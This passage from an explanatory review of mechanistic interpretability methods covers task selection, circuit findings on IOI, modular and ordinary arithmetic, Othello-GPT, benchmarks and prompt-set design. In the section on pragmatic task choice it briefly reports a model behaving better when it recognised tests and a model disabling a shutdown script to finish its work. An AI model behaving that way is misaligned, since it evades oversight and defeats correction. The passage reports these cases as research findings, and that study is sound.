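Wang and colleagues call this kind of research "streetlight interpretability", after the joke about a man who searches for his keys under a streetlight because that is where he can see. Researchers study behaviours that they already know about and expect to be able to explain. Wang and colleagues thought IOI was probably not representative of how hard interpretability is in general, or of the behaviours that people would most like to understand. If one behaviour in ten is easy to explain and researchers study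 only the easy ones, they could succeed every time and learn nothing about the rest.

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025), a review by researchers from many of the field's main organisations, raises the same objection that people define the tasks. IOI is a natural category to someone who knows grammar, but a network may have no mechanism that corresponds to it. The review also notes that a single task can contain large variation, and that researchers have had less success with arbitrary circuits than with the ones they picked.

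Stephen Casper, an AI safety researcher, is more critical. In a 2023 series of posts on interpretability, he complained that the best-known circuit papers didn't explain how their tasks were chosen. Some of the results could therefore come from something like p-hacking, in which a scientist tries many analyses and reports the one that worked. He wants researchers to explain their choices. Wang and colleagues did, but they chose their task because they expected it to be easy, which is the practice he objects to. A list of the tasks that researchers tried and dropped would be more informative, because it would give readers some idea of how often the methods fail.

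His other main argument is about the simple rule. When a person can solve the task by writing a short program, the researcher can easily guess what the network might be doing and only has to check the guess. But people use neural networks for problems they can't write programs for, so Casper expects the failures that matter in advanced systems to have complicated causes. He thinks the hard part of explaining those failures is finding a good hypothesis, and researchers skip that part when they study an algorithmic task. He also warns that finding a subnetwork that performs a task is less impressive than it sounds, because other researchers have obtained working networks just by deleting the parts of a network that didn't help.

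Defenders of simple tasks reply that studying them produces useful methods and general findings. Wang and colleagues developed path patching to trace the IOI circuit. Nanda argued that a few well-understood circuits would also let researchers check less laborious methods by comparing their results with what is already known. Studying the IOI task also led to general findings that the researchers hadn't guessed beforehand, such as backup heads and the reuse of induction heads to detect a repeated name. In a comment on *EIS V Blind Spots in AI Safety Interpretability Research*, one reader replied to Casper that a deep understanding of small mechanisms can be useful in ways that are hard to predict.

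These replies are convincing about methods, since other researchers have used path patching on many other tasks. They don't answer the objection about selection. Backup heads may be rarer in other behaviours, and a method that works on an easy circuit may fail on a harder one. Casper accepts part of the defence. He praised the ablation tests in the IOI study and wants exploratory work on toy problems to continue, though not to make up most of the field's research.

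### Choosing tasks by their practical use

Nanda has since changed his priorities. In December 2025, the interpretability team he leads at Google DeepMind announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had given up on completely reverse engineering neural networks. The team now starts from a "North Star", a goal that would help the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AI with broadly human-level abilities) go well. It then chooses a proxy task, an objective test on today's models that measures progress towards that goal. Success on a good proxy task would convince the researchers that they had come closer to the goal.

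The Google DeepMind team's main example comes from Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release. The rate of bad behaviour on Anthropic's existing alignment tests had fallen to 0%, but the model had become much better at recognising tests and was choosing its most ethical behaviour when it did. The goal was to learn how the model behaves when it doesn't think it is being tested, and the proxy task was to suppress its awareness in the tests available. Anthropic researchers found a direction in the activations associated with this awareness and subtracted it while the model ran. The rate then rose to about 8%. The Google DeepMind team acknowledges that the direction might also contain concepts related to bad behaviour, in which case subtracting it could have caused some of that 8%, but doesn't think this happened.

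*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* also suggests the proxy tasks of finding the hidden goal of a model trained to have one, and predicting which changes to a prompt will stop an unwanted behaviour. No short rule solves either task, and the answer isn't one of two tokens. The team also no longer regards GPT-2 small or toy models as good places to start exploring, because these models' quirks may not occur in the most capable models. It would still support a project on them that had a convincing goal and proxy task.

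Under the older criteria, researchers chose a task that suited patching. The team now chooses the task first and then tries the simplest methods, including ones that don't look inside the model. For example, the team investigated why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would shut it down before it had finished a set of maths problems. The researchers read the model's written reasoning and found that it was confused about which instruction took priority. When they stated in the prompt that shutdown took priority, the model always complied, so they didn't need to trace a circuit.

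The team still focuses partly on what is easy to explain. In a footnote, it describes networks as having some legible structure, which accounts for the main features of their behaviour, and a long tail of messy heuristics that also affect performance. It thinks interpretability's successes have come from the legible structure and that researchers have made little progress on the heuristics. It is willing to ignore the heuristics, or bound how much they can matter, if that is enough for the goal. This is close to Wang and colleagues' view of which behaviours are easy to explain, but the team uses practical value to decide which easy parts deserve attention.

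Some readers objected that scientists can rarely predict which research will matter. One commenter asked whether Newton or Darwin could have planned their work around its eventual effects. The team concedes that undirected research may produce the biggest breakthroughs and wants some of the field to continue it, but claims that too many interpretability researchers already prefer such work.

Leo Gao defended the aim of full understanding in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*. He expects future AI to be very different from current models, and he thinks researchers who know why a safety method works can better tell when it is about to fail. On this view, small models and simple behaviours are useful because researchers can develop rigorous methods on them before moving to larger models. A commenter replied that full understanding is probably impossible, since no person could hold every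 detail of a large model in mind. The commenter had once been more hopeful that partial arguments would be enough, but cited self-repair and negative heads as reasons for doubt. Both phenomena appear in the IOI circuit, so an easy task can provide evidence about much larger questions.

*Scalable End-to-End Interpretability* proposes a third way to choose tasks. The goal is to train AI assistants to interpret other models, so the tasks must supply a lot of training data and be impossible to do well without learning about the model's internal structure. Examples are predicting the effect of an intervention on the model and finding the neurons that switch a given behaviour on or off. Nobody has to guess the mechanism in advance, which removes Casper's objection to simple rules. But the assistant's knowledge is useful only if people can extract it, so the proposal also requires the assistant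 to pass its information through a form that people can inspect.

The pragmatic approach has gained support in 2026. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (2026) argues that the field should judge explanations partly by what they enable people to do, though it accepts that exploratory work has value without an immediate use. That standard would give researchers a reason to prefer behaviours that someone needs to predict or change.

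*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller et al., 2026) argues that a practical task doesn't remove the problem of narrow inputs. Success on a proxy task is informative only if the structure researchers found also matters outside that task's inputs. Suppose researchers change a model's activations and it refuses more of the harmful requests in their test set. This shows that the change works under the tested conditions, but not that it will work against a new jailbreak (a prompt written to get around the model's refusals). Several explanations of the model's internals could account for the same success, and some would fail on the new prompts.

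The Google DeepMind team also recognises this danger, and gives the example of a lie detector that catches only models that write "I should lie now". Such a detector could score perfectly on a test and still miss real deception. The team recommends that researchers keep looking for ways the proxy could differ from the goal, including by testing on other distributions. Joshi and colleagues go further and want researchers to state which explanations their evidence rules out, and under what conditions the result should carry over to other inputs.

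## Whether algorithmic tasks do yield clear mechanisms

Wang and colleagues expected algorithmic tasks to give models discrete components that researchers could find and name. The best evidence for this comes from modular addition, in which a model adds two whole numbers and gives the remainder after division by a fixed number, the modulus. Hours on a clock add this way with a modulus of 12, so three hours after 10 o'clock is 1 o'clock.

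### Modular addition in a small transformer

*Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) studies a one-layer transformer trained on modular addition with a modulus of 113. Given 100 and 30, the model should answer 17, because 130 is 17 more than 113. It was trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers and tested on the rest. It quickly memorised the training pairs but failed on the others until about 10,000 passes through the training data, when its accuracy on new pairs rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed success grokking.

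The trained network turns addition into rotation. It places each number n on a circle at an angle of 360° × k × n ÷ 113, where k is a whole number called the frequency. For k = 14 and the sum 100 + 30, the calculation is as follows:

1. Convert each number to the cosine and sine of its angle. Ignoring whole turns, 100 is at 140° (cosine −0.77, sine 0.64) and 30 is at 258° (cosine −0.21, sine −0.98).
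2. Combine them to get the cosine and sine of the total angle, using the standard identities
   - cos(A + B) = cos A cos B − sin A sin B = 0.79
   - sin(A + B) = sin A cos B + cos A sin B = 0.62

These belong to an angle of 38°, which is 140° + 258° minus a full turn.
3. Score every possible answer c, whose angle is C, with cos(A + B − C). The number 17 is also at 38°, so it gets the highest possible score of 1.
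4. Repeat this at other frequencies and add the scores.

The last step is necessary because several answers can be close together on a single circle. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) makes this point about the same algorithm, noting that neighbours of the right answer also get high scores. At k = 14, the neighbours of 17 on the circle are 9 and 25. The network that Nanda and colleagues studied mainly uses five frequencies. If all five had equal weight, which is only roughly true, the scores for three possible answers would be

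| Answer | k = 14 | k = 35 | k = 41 | k = 42 | k = 52 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 (right) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 5.00 |
| 18 | 0.71 | −0.37 | −0.65 | −0.69 | −0.97 | −1.97 |
| 25 | 1.00 | −0.99 | 0.82 | 0.99 | −0.42 | 1.40 |

At k = 14 alone, 25 is almost tied with 17, but the other frequencies separate them.

Nanda and colleagues found this structure in the weights and then tested it by changing the network. A formula with a single frequency explained at least 85% of the variation in 433 of the 512 neurons. Replacing those neurons' activations with the formula's values raised the loss by only 3%. Removing everything from the logits except the five frequencies reduced the loss by 70%, so the other frequencies had been acting as noise. Removing the sines and cosines of the five frequencies from the neurons' output made the model do worse than random guessing.

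This explanation is far more complete than any that exists for IOI. It covers the weights as well as the activations, and the researchers could check it on every possible input. But the network learned only one task, so its components serve no other purpose. A language model that learns addition along with many other things may have a less clear mechanism for it.

### The Clock and the Pizza

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) asked whether networks always find this algorithm, which the paper calls the Clock. They trained many transformers on addition modulo 59 and reported that some had learned a different algorithm, which they called the Pizza.

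The Clock requires multiplication, because the formula for cos(A + B) contains products such as cos A × cos B. Attention can do this, since a head multiplies the information it copies by a weight that also depends on the input. Zhong and colleagues removed this ability from one model by fixing its attention at a constant value, and the model still learned the task. According to their analysis, it averages the positions of the two numbers and computes the answer from the midpoint.

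For example, on a clock face, 12 + 1, 10 + 3 and 6 + 7 all give 1. The midpoint between 12 and 1 lies near the edge, in the direction the hour hand points at half past 12. The midpoint between 10 and 3 lies in the same direction but much nearer the centre, and the midpoint between 6 and 7 lies on the opposite side. All three midpoints are on one line through the centre, and every other answer has its own line. The network therefore only has to find the line closest to the midpoint, and the regions around the lines look like slices of pizza.

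For an answer c, and with w = 2πk ÷ 59, the two algorithms give these scores:

- Clock: cos(w(a + b − c))
- Pizza: |cos(w(a − b) ÷ 2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

The extra factor is the midpoint's distance from the centre. It is 0.97 for 12 and 1 on the clock face but 0.26 for 10 and 3, so the Pizza gives the right answer much less support in the second case. The Pizza fails completely for opposite numbers because their midpoint is at the centre, so it can't distinguish 1 + 7 from 2 + 8, which have different answers. Using several circles reduces this problem, because numbers that are opposite on one circle are usually not opposite on another. Zhong and colleagues found that the constant-attention model's accuracy was 32.8% with one circle and 91.4% with three. A model with normal attention reached 100% with three.

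When they isolated one circle, the Pizza formula also explained 99% of the variation in the constant-attention model's logits, compared with 75% for the Clock formula. They then trained networks on the same task and modulus, with attention partway between constant and normal. Networks with attention closer to normal tended towards the Clock, though wider networks needed attention closer to normal before they switched.

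The choice of inputs matters even here. When a and b are equal, the extra factor is 1 and the two formulas are identical, so a researcher who tested only pairs like 20 + 20 couldn't tell the algorithms apart, however many pairs they tested.

### Two algorithms or one

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, dispute that the two kinds of network differ. They downloaded one model of each kind from Zhong and colleagues and examined the inputs to groups of neurons that share a frequency. In both models these inputs formed the same flat disc, the shape that averaging produces, and two dimensions accounted for over 99% of the variation. They also trained hundreds of new networks, and on this measure those with constant attention were almost indistinguishable from those with normal attention. They conclude that the Clock is possible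 in theory but that networks don't learn it in practice.

If they are right, the best-known explanation in this area correctly describes the circles and frequencies but gets a central step wrong. Their evidence is strong for the quantities they measured, mainly the inputs to the neurons, whereas Zhong and colleagues relied on the logits and how the logits respond to changes in each number. The mathematical argument also assumes that each neuron's input is one wave in a plus one wave in b. This is a good approximation of real networks, but assuming it rules out the Clock's multiplication from the start.

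In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) had already proposed a description that covers both algorithms. It resembles the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which is about finding a number from its remainders. The numbers below 91 that leave remainder 3 when divided by 7 include 3, 10 and 17, and those that leave remainder 10 when divided by 13 include 10, 23 and 36. Only 10 meets both conditions. On this account, each frequency in the network narrows down the answer approximately, as k = 14 does when it favours 9, 17 and 25, and the frequencies together leave one candidate. McCracken and colleagues found this pattern in networks with one to four layers and showed that the number of frequencies a network needs grows only with the logarithm of the modulus.

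Whether the networks share an algorithm therefore depends partly on how detailed the description is. The general account may be enough to predict which wrong answers get high scores, but editing a network's weights requires knowing how it combines the two numbers.

Researchers also disagree about how common circles are. *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) calls the circular arrangement of numbers "a robust empirical regularity" across studies of modular addition, and lists Zhong and colleagues' study among them. But only 34% of the one-layer transformers that Zhong and colleagues trained met their criterion for circles, as did 6% to 12% of the deeper ones. Others arranged the numbers in lines or more complicated curves, which the researchers left unexplained. Because the criterion was strict and the researchers deliberately varied the attention and width, these percentages don't measure how often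 an ordinary transformer learns circles. Still, the results show that an explanation of one well-behaved network may not apply to another that performs the same task with perfect accuracy.

Sometimes a mechanism looks messy only because the researcher has used the wrong tool. Networks trained on modular multiplication seemed to use every frequency at once, which suggested that they had no simple algorithm. According to *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026), this happened because researchers had used a transform suited to addition. Multiplication becomes addition if each number is written as a power of a suitable base. Modulo 7, for example, 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, so 2 × 6 is 3⁵, which is 5. A transform based on these exponents showed that the network used only a few frequencies, with neurons grouped neatly by frequency.

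The basic approach also appears outside transformers. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) found periodic features and the same trigonometric identities in an image-generating network that adds numbers shown as pictures.

### Ordinary arithmetic in language models

Ordinary addition also has a short written procedure, which is to add in columns and carry. Three studies examined how language models do arithmetic, and none found that procedure.

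In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied how four language models answer prompts such as "226 − 68 =". They covered the four basic operations, kept each number and result to a single token, and used only prompts that the model answered correctly. In Llama 3 8B, they found a circuit with a faithfulness of 0.96. It consists of most of the MLPs and a few attention heads that bring the numbers and the operator to the last position.

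They then looked inside the MLPs and found that about 200 neurons per layer in the second half of the model were enough to produce the answers. Many of these neurons responded to patterns a person could recognise. One was active on subtractions with a result between 150 and 180, and it raised the logits of numbers in that range. Some responded when the first number was even. Each neuron raises the logit of the right answer only slightly, but more neurons support the right answer than any other answer. Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics". They could assign 91% of the important neurons to at least one type of heuristic.

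If the model relies on these rules, removing the neurons for one type of rule should reduce accuracy most on prompts that fit it. That happened for most types, with an average fall of 29 percentage points from a starting accuracy of 95%. The model still answered most prompts correctly, partly because other rules supported the same answers. Removing the neurons for all the rules relevant to a prompt reduced accuracy much more than removing the same number of neurons for irrelevant rules.

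The percentage of classified neurons is less impressive than it sounds. The researchers chose the rule types by looking at the neurons, and a neuron counted as following a rule if 60% of its activity overlapped with what the rule predicted. They also didn't test the neurons on other text, where the neurons might have different main functions, as Olah found with arithmetic.

In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) studied two of the same models, GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, along with Llama 3.1 8B, and reached a different conclusion. They used all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. They found that the models represent a number by its position on circles that repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100 numbers, plus a line for its overall size. Because of the line, they call the whole shape a helix.

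For 36 + 59, the circles would give the following information:

| Circle repeats every | 36 | 59 | Sum | What it shows about the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | It is odd |
| 5 | 1 | 4 | 0 | It is a multiple of 5 |
| 10 | 6 | 9 | 5 | It ends in 5 |
| 100 | 36 | 59 | 95 | It is 95, or differs from 95 by a multiple of 100 |

According to Kantamneni and Tegmark, GPT-J uses a few attention heads to move the two helices to the last position. MLPs in layers 14 to 18 combine them into a helix for the sum, and later MLPs turn that into the answer. The researchers consider this a form of the Clock.

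They tested the helix by activation patching. They ran GPT-J on a sum with the wrong first number, then replaced the activation for that number with one built from their formula for the right number. The formula uses only nine terms, but at the best layer it raised the logit of the right answer by 7.21, compared with 8.34 for the model's real activation and 3.09 for a polynomial with the same number of terms. On integer division, multiplying by 1.5 and solving a simple equation, the helix had less effect than a standard method of compressing activations to the same size, so the models probably represent numbers in other ways too.

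In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic applied the attribution graphs described earlier to a more recent model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. They found that the model adds two-digit numbers by parallel paths, one estimating the size of the answer and another finding its last digit. If the first path puts 36 + 59 between 88 and 97, and the second gives a last digit of 5, the answer can only be 95. The last digit comes from features that work like entries in an addition table. A blogger's summary of the study, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model – Review*, gives the example of a feature that is active when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9, and promotes answers ending in 5.

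### Whether the accounts of arithmetic conflict

| | Nikankin and colleagues | Kantamneni and Tegmark | Lindsey and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | Llama 3 8B and 70B, Pythia-6.9B, GPT-J | GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B, Llama 3.1 8B | Claude 3.5 Haiku |
| Arithmetic | Four operations on one-token numbers | Mainly addition, 0 to 99 | Addition of two-digit numbers |
| Unit of explanation | Neurons | Shapes formed by the activations | Transcoder features |
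| Proposed mechanism | Many separate rules | Rotation on several circles | Parallel paths for size and last digit |

The accounts differ largely because the researchers examined different things. A neuron that responds to even numbers could get its information from the circle that repeats every 2. The last-digit path in Claude does the same job as the circle that repeats every 10, and the estimate of size could come from the line or the largest circle. In all three accounts, the model works out several partial facts about the answer in parallel and combines them at the end.

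Researchers still disagree about whether these parts form one procedure. Kantamneni and Tegmark think the MLPs rotate the helices, a single operation that applies to every pair of numbers. Nikankin and colleagues think the neurons are separate rules that together happen to cover most pairs, and they regard periodic features as only part of the mechanism.

The models' mistakes favour the second view, though not decisively. GPT-J gets only 80.5% of the sums from 0 to 99 right and Pythia-6.9B gets 77.2%, whereas exact rotation would get them all right. But a noisy version of the Clock would also make mistakes, because neighbouring answers have similar scores. Neither study's main tests can settle this, since both used only prompts the models answered correctly. Nikankin and colleagues did compare right and wrong answers, and found that the rules gave slightly less total support to the correct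 number when the model was wrong.

GPT-J's representation of numbers changes sharply at 100, which is another sign that the mechanism isn't uniform. Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted only numbers below 100, so their evidence for one helix comes from the range where a single helix fits well. A study that included larger numbers might need a second explanation for them.

How models read numbers also limits these findings. Nikankin and colleagues point out that column addition requires separating the digits, which is hard when "226" is one token, so a model that reads one digit at a time might use a different method. The most recent language model in these studies dates from 2024. Current models are much better at mathematics and can write out their working over many tokens, so they may not do arithmetic in the same way.

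### Othello-GPT

Othello-GPT has caused a similar dispute. It is a transformer that Kenneth Li and colleagues trained in 2022 to predict legal moves in the board game Othello, using only lists of moves, without the rules or a view of the board. A move is legal if it traps a line of the opponent's pieces between two of the player's own, and the trapped pieces then change colour. A short program can predict legal moves by keeping track of the board, so the task is algorithmic.

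Li and colleagues found that the model keeps track of the board. They trained probes to read the contents of each square from the activations, then altered the activations to change the colour of a piece. The model then predicted moves that were legal on the altered board. Their probes were small neural networks because simpler ones did badly. Nanda later found that a simple linear probe works if it classifies pieces as belonging to the current player or the opponent, instead of as black or white. As with modular multiplication, the structure became clear once the researcher described it in the right terms.

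This looks like the discrete intermediate result we would expect from the argument for algorithmic tasks, but the board could be easy to read even if the method of computing it is not. Nikankin and colleagues cite concurrent work from 2024, *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, which concluded that the model predicts legal moves with many separate rules. One such rule might flip a particular piece when the player has just moved to one square and already holds another.

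Both findings can be true, because one is about what the model represents and the other is about how the model computes it. Nikankin and colleagues think that heuristics can be reliable enough for a board game, while no single rule is likely to work for every arithmetic result. That contrast holds for numbers of any length, but their prompts only used numbers up to about 1,000. With so few possible inputs, a large enough set of rules could get every answer right without being a general method of arithmetic.

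### An algorithmic task and an algorithmic mechanism

These cases show that an algorithmic task doesn't guarantee an algorithmic mechanism, in which the model computes the answer in a short sequence of discrete steps. Training rewards correct answers on the training text, and many loose rules together can sometimes produce those answers as well as a single procedure can.

A mechanism can also consist of discrete steps and still be wrong. Readers of the IOI study raised this objection to its three-step procedure, in which the model finds the repeated name, drops it and outputs the other name. English grammar has no such rule. "Mary" is the natural ending to "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" because John is the giver and people rarely give things to themselves. Counting names happens to give the same answer here.

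The two rules give different results if an extra sentence mentions the recipient again. For example, a sentence saying that Mary was in a good mood might come before the one in which John gives the drink. The answer is still "Mary", but both names now occur twice, so looking for a repeated name doesn't help. Wang and colleagues used their knowledge of the circuit to design sentences like this, and GPT-2 small makes many more mistakes on them.

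So the circuit's algorithm finds the name that occurs once, which is a heuristic for finding the indirect object. The explanation can still be right, and the mistakes are good evidence for it. But saying that the circuit identifies indirect objects describes the task rather than the mechanism. The difference doesn't show up on the templates because both rules give the same answer on all of them.

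The same caution applies to any task a researcher defines with a rule. If several procedures give the same answers on all the prompts, the model may be using any of them, and measuring its accuracy won't reveal which. To find out, the researcher needs some inputs on which the procedures give different answers.

### Models whose mechanism is known in advance

In all these cases, researchers have had to judge explanations without knowing the true mechanism. Tracr, a tool that Google DeepMind researchers released in 2023, lets them choose the mechanism in advance. A researcher writes a short program in RASP, a language designed to match the operations a transformer can perform, and Tracr converts it into transformer weights. If a discovery method then attributes a step to the wrong component, the researcher can find the error by checking the program.

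However, compiled models are unrealistically tidy. Each part does the job specified in the program, and the weights contain no leftovers from training. Testing on compiled models can therefore rule out methods that are unlikely to work elsewhere, but a method that passes may still fail on a trained network.

InterpBench, a collection of small transformers that Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues published in 2024, combines trained weights with known circuits. The researchers train each transformer to reproduce a known circuit. During training, they repeatedly swap the activation of one component for its value on another input. They penalise the network if its output doesn't change as it would in the known circuit, or if components outside the circuit affect the output. Some of the InterpBench models copy Tracr programs, and one performs a version of IOI.

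Because the circuits in these models are known, researchers can count the components that a method correctly includes and those it wrongly adds. Faithfulness scores don't measure this, since a circuit can score well while including the wrong components.

Even so, knowing the program doesn't always settle which components belong in the circuit. Suppose a component of a compiled model outputs the same constant on every input, and a later step depends on that constant. Setting the output to zero breaks the model, which suggests the component belongs in the circuit, but replacing the output with its average changes nothing, which suggests it doesn't. A researcher has to decide whether the circuit should include such components before scoring a method against it.

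These models also can't show how often ordinary training produces clear mechanisms, because their designers built one into each. Researchers can still use them to test whether a method finds a clear mechanism when one exists. A model built from a bag of heuristics would be a harder test, and researchers would have to decide in advance what a correct explanation of it looked like.

### Whether methods that work on IOI work on other tasks

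The MIB benchmark from Mueller and colleagues tests discovery methods on IOI, arithmetic and two sets of multiple-choice questions, in language models from GPT-2 small to Llama 3.1 8B. It also uses the IOI model from InterpBench, whose correct circuit is known. Two kinds of method did best at finding circuits. One estimates the effect of every connection from the model's gradients, which measure how sensitive the output is to small changes. The other learns which connections it can remove without changing the model's behaviour.

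That is encouraging for methods developed on IOI, but the multiple-choice questions are more like IOI than they seem. To answer a science question, a model has to use scientific knowledge to select an option, then find and output that option's letter. The second step is a short procedure much like the one for IOI. The benchmark's contrast inputs change the letters or the order of the options, so they mainly reveal the components that select a letter. A method could do well on these inputs without finding the mechanism that supplies the scientific knowledge.

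Arithmetic also illustrates that a high faithfulness score doesn't show what kind of mechanism a model has. Nikankin and colleagues found an arithmetic circuit that scored higher on faithfulness than the IOI circuit did in Wang and colleagues' study, but its neurons seemed to follow hundreds of loose rules. The discovery method located the MLPs that matter, and would have done so whether they contained a neat algorithm or a bag of heuristics, so researchers had to examine the neurons to tell which.

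Circuits also seem to preserve less of a model's behaviour on science questions than on IOI, the easier task. In the 2026 study by Zhang and colleagues, the small circuit for science questions reproduced fewer of its model's correct choices than the IOI circuit did. The two circuits came from different models and differ in size, so the task may not be the only reason for the gap. To isolate its effect, researchers would have to run the same method on both tasks in one model and compare circuits of equal size.

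## Writing the prompt set

Once researchers have chosen a task, they usually write a program that generates hundreds or thousands of prompts for it. Small decisions in that program, such as which name comes first, can change the circuit they find. A careful procedure has six steps:

1. Write several templates that express the task in different ways.
2. Balance anything that could give the answer away, such as the order of the names.
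3. Vary the words that fill the slots.
4. Decide whether to keep only the prompts that the model gets right.
5. Draw several samples of prompts and find a circuit on each.
6. Report the results for each template separately.

### Templates, balance and fillers

With only one template, a researcher can't tell whether a circuit depends on the wording. Wang and colleagues used 15 templates for indirect object identification (IOI), each in two name orders. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (Wu, Tonin and Cevher, 2026) uses 15 sentence frames for subject-verb agreement, where the model has to choose a verb form that matches the subject. The frames include "The [noun] from the [nouns]" and "The [nouns] said the [noun]", and each has a singular and a plural version.

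Balancing the prompt set removes shortcuts to the right answer. Suppose every IOI prompt mentions the giver first, as in "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to". A model could then get every answer right by outputting the second name. If half the prompts begin "When Mary and John", that shortcut works only half the time. The same applies to any other property that could predict the answer, such as whether the correct verb is singular.

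Filling the slots at random is easy but can produce odd sentences. Punzo, Cinà and Pezzelle (2026), in *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models*, needed plausible ones because they were studying whether models expect a person or a thing to come next. Their single template was "The [patient] was [verb] by the". A word like "engineer" is likely after "The bridge was inspected by the", and a word like "storm" is likely after "The bridge was flooded by the". They had GPT 5.4 propose sets of nouns and verbs that go together, checked the sets by hand, and then combined the words within each set.

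The answer words need variety too. After "The ship was maneuvered by the", a model will prefer "captain" to "lawyer", although both are people. Punzo and colleagues therefore compared the average logit of 400 to 450 words for people with that of a similar number of words for things. They also suggest evaluating the circuit on words or sets of words that were not used to find it, which would be a stricter test than the one they ran.

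### Keeping only the prompts the model gets right

Many researchers discard prompts the model gets wrong, since patching can't locate the source of a behaviour the model doesn't show. The animacy study shows how much this and other filters can remove. Each pair in the table has one prompt that calls for a person and a matching one that calls for a thing.

| Filter | Pairs left | Share of original |
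|---|---|---|
| None | 20,000 | 100% |
| Another model, Llama 3.3 70B, rates both prompts as plausible | 16,305 | 82% |
| The noun and verb are single tokens in all four models studied | 9,532 | 48% |
| GPT-2 small prefers the right kind of word after both prompts | 4,721 | 24% |

The other three models, which have 3 to 4 billion parameters, succeeded on 4,300 to 4,734 pairs. Guessing would succeed on a quarter of the pairs, so the models were clearly sensitive to animacy, but they failed about half the time. Punzo and colleagues then searched for circuits using 500 pairs on which the model showed a strong preference, and tested the circuits on the rest of the successful pairs. They acknowledge that their circuits therefore don't explain the model's failures or show how common the mechanism is across the full dataset.

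Filtering out the prompts a model gets wrong matters more when its success rate is low. GPT-2 small gets 99.3% of IOI prompts right, so filtering removes almost nothing. In the animacy study it removes half the prompts, and those that remain may be the ones where the mechanism is simplest. The failures are still useful as a separate test set, because a circuit that explains the model's behaviour should reproduce its mistakes. When Zhang and colleagues tested the IOI circuit, it mostly failed to reproduce them.

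Filtering out the prompts a model gets wrong can also unbalance the prompt set. Suppose a researcher writes 1,000 prompts from each of two templates, and the model gets 900 right from the first and 300 from the second. The filtered set is then 75% first template and 25% second. The researcher can restore the balance by sampling 300 prompts from each, and should report both success rates.

A researcher comparing several models must also choose which prompts to keep, because each model succeeds on different ones. If each model is studied on the prompts it gets right, differences between the circuits could come from the prompts. Keeping only prompts that all the models get right makes the comparison fairer, but the set is smaller and probably easier. Punzo and colleagues used a separate set for each model in their main experiments and also ran the search on a shared set as a check.

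### Comparing circuits with the Jaccard index

To find out whether a circuit depends on the prompts, researchers find circuits on two sets of prompts and compare them. The usual measure is the Jaccard index, where an edge is a connection between two components:

Jaccard index = edges in both circuits ÷ edges in at least one circuit

Two circuits with 100 edges each that share 50 contain 150 different edges, so their index is 50 ÷ 150 = 0.33, which is lower than many people would expect for circuits that share half their edges. The index also falls when the circuits differ in size. If a 50-edge circuit lies entirely inside a 200-edge one, the index is only 0.25.

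Two circuits can also overlap by chance. If each contains a random fraction p of the model's edges, their expected Jaccard index is about p ÷ (2 − p), which is 0.11 for circuits with 20% of the edges and 0.01 for circuits with 2%. An index of 0.15 could therefore be mostly chance overlap for the larger circuits, but it is well above chance for the smaller ones.

In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025), Méloux, Portet and Peyrard examined how stable circuits are under EAP-IG, a widely used method that estimates the importance of every edge from the model's gradients. According to Wu and colleagues, they found that the circuits changed significantly when they drew new prompts from the same distribution, and could change dramatically when they paraphrased the prompts. Wu and colleagues discuss these two kinds of variance along with a third that Miller and colleagues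 had noticed:

| Name | What the researcher changes | What varies |
|---|---|---|
| Resampling variance | The sample of prompts, from the same distribution | The circuit |
| Rephrasing variance | The wording of the prompts | The circuit |
| Sample-wise variance | The single prompt on which a circuit is scored | The faithfulness score |

### Resampling variance

Wu and colleagues trace part of the resampling variance to the way EAP-IG scores edges. The method moves the input gradually from the contrast input to the original, averages the gradient over the steps, and multiplies that average by the total change in the edge's activation. The resulting score can be wrong if the activation changes most where the output hardly responds to it. Their method, CEAP, instead multiplies the gradient at each step by the activation's change in that step and adds up the results.

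An example based on the one in their proof has two edges and three steps:

| | Change in activation at each step | Gradient at each step | True effect | EAP-IG score | CEAP score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edge A | 0.33, 1.00, 0.33 | 1, 0, 1 | 0.67 | 1.67 × 0.67 = 1.11 | 0.67 |
| Edge B | 1.00, 1.00, 1.00 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 1.00 | 3.00 × 0.33 = 1.00 | 1.00 |

EAP-IG ranks A above B, although B has the larger effect. The proof covers only cases like this one, where the effects of different edges add up, but outputs do add up in the residual stream.

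To test CEAP, Wu and colleagues drew four samples of 1,000 prompts from a set of about 10,000, found a circuit on each, and measured the overlap between all six pairs of circuits with the Jaccard index. They did this for IOI, subject-verb agreement and a task about comparing years, in four models from GPT-2 small to Pythia-2.8B. By this measure, CEAP's circuits were at least as stable across samples as EAP-IG's, and often more stable, but they weren't consistently more faithful.

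High overlap between circuits found on different samples shows only that the circuit is stable on one distribution. In the animacy study, circuits from three samples had Jaccard indices of 0.8 to 1.0. Punzo and colleagues then tested the circuits on passive sentences from another dataset, where the possible answers were names of people and things. GPT-2 small was right 86% of the time, but its circuit was right only 5% of the time. When they changed the sentences but kept the original answer words, the same circuit was right 95% of the time. Drawing more samples from the original template wouldn't have revealed this difference.

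### Rephrasing variance

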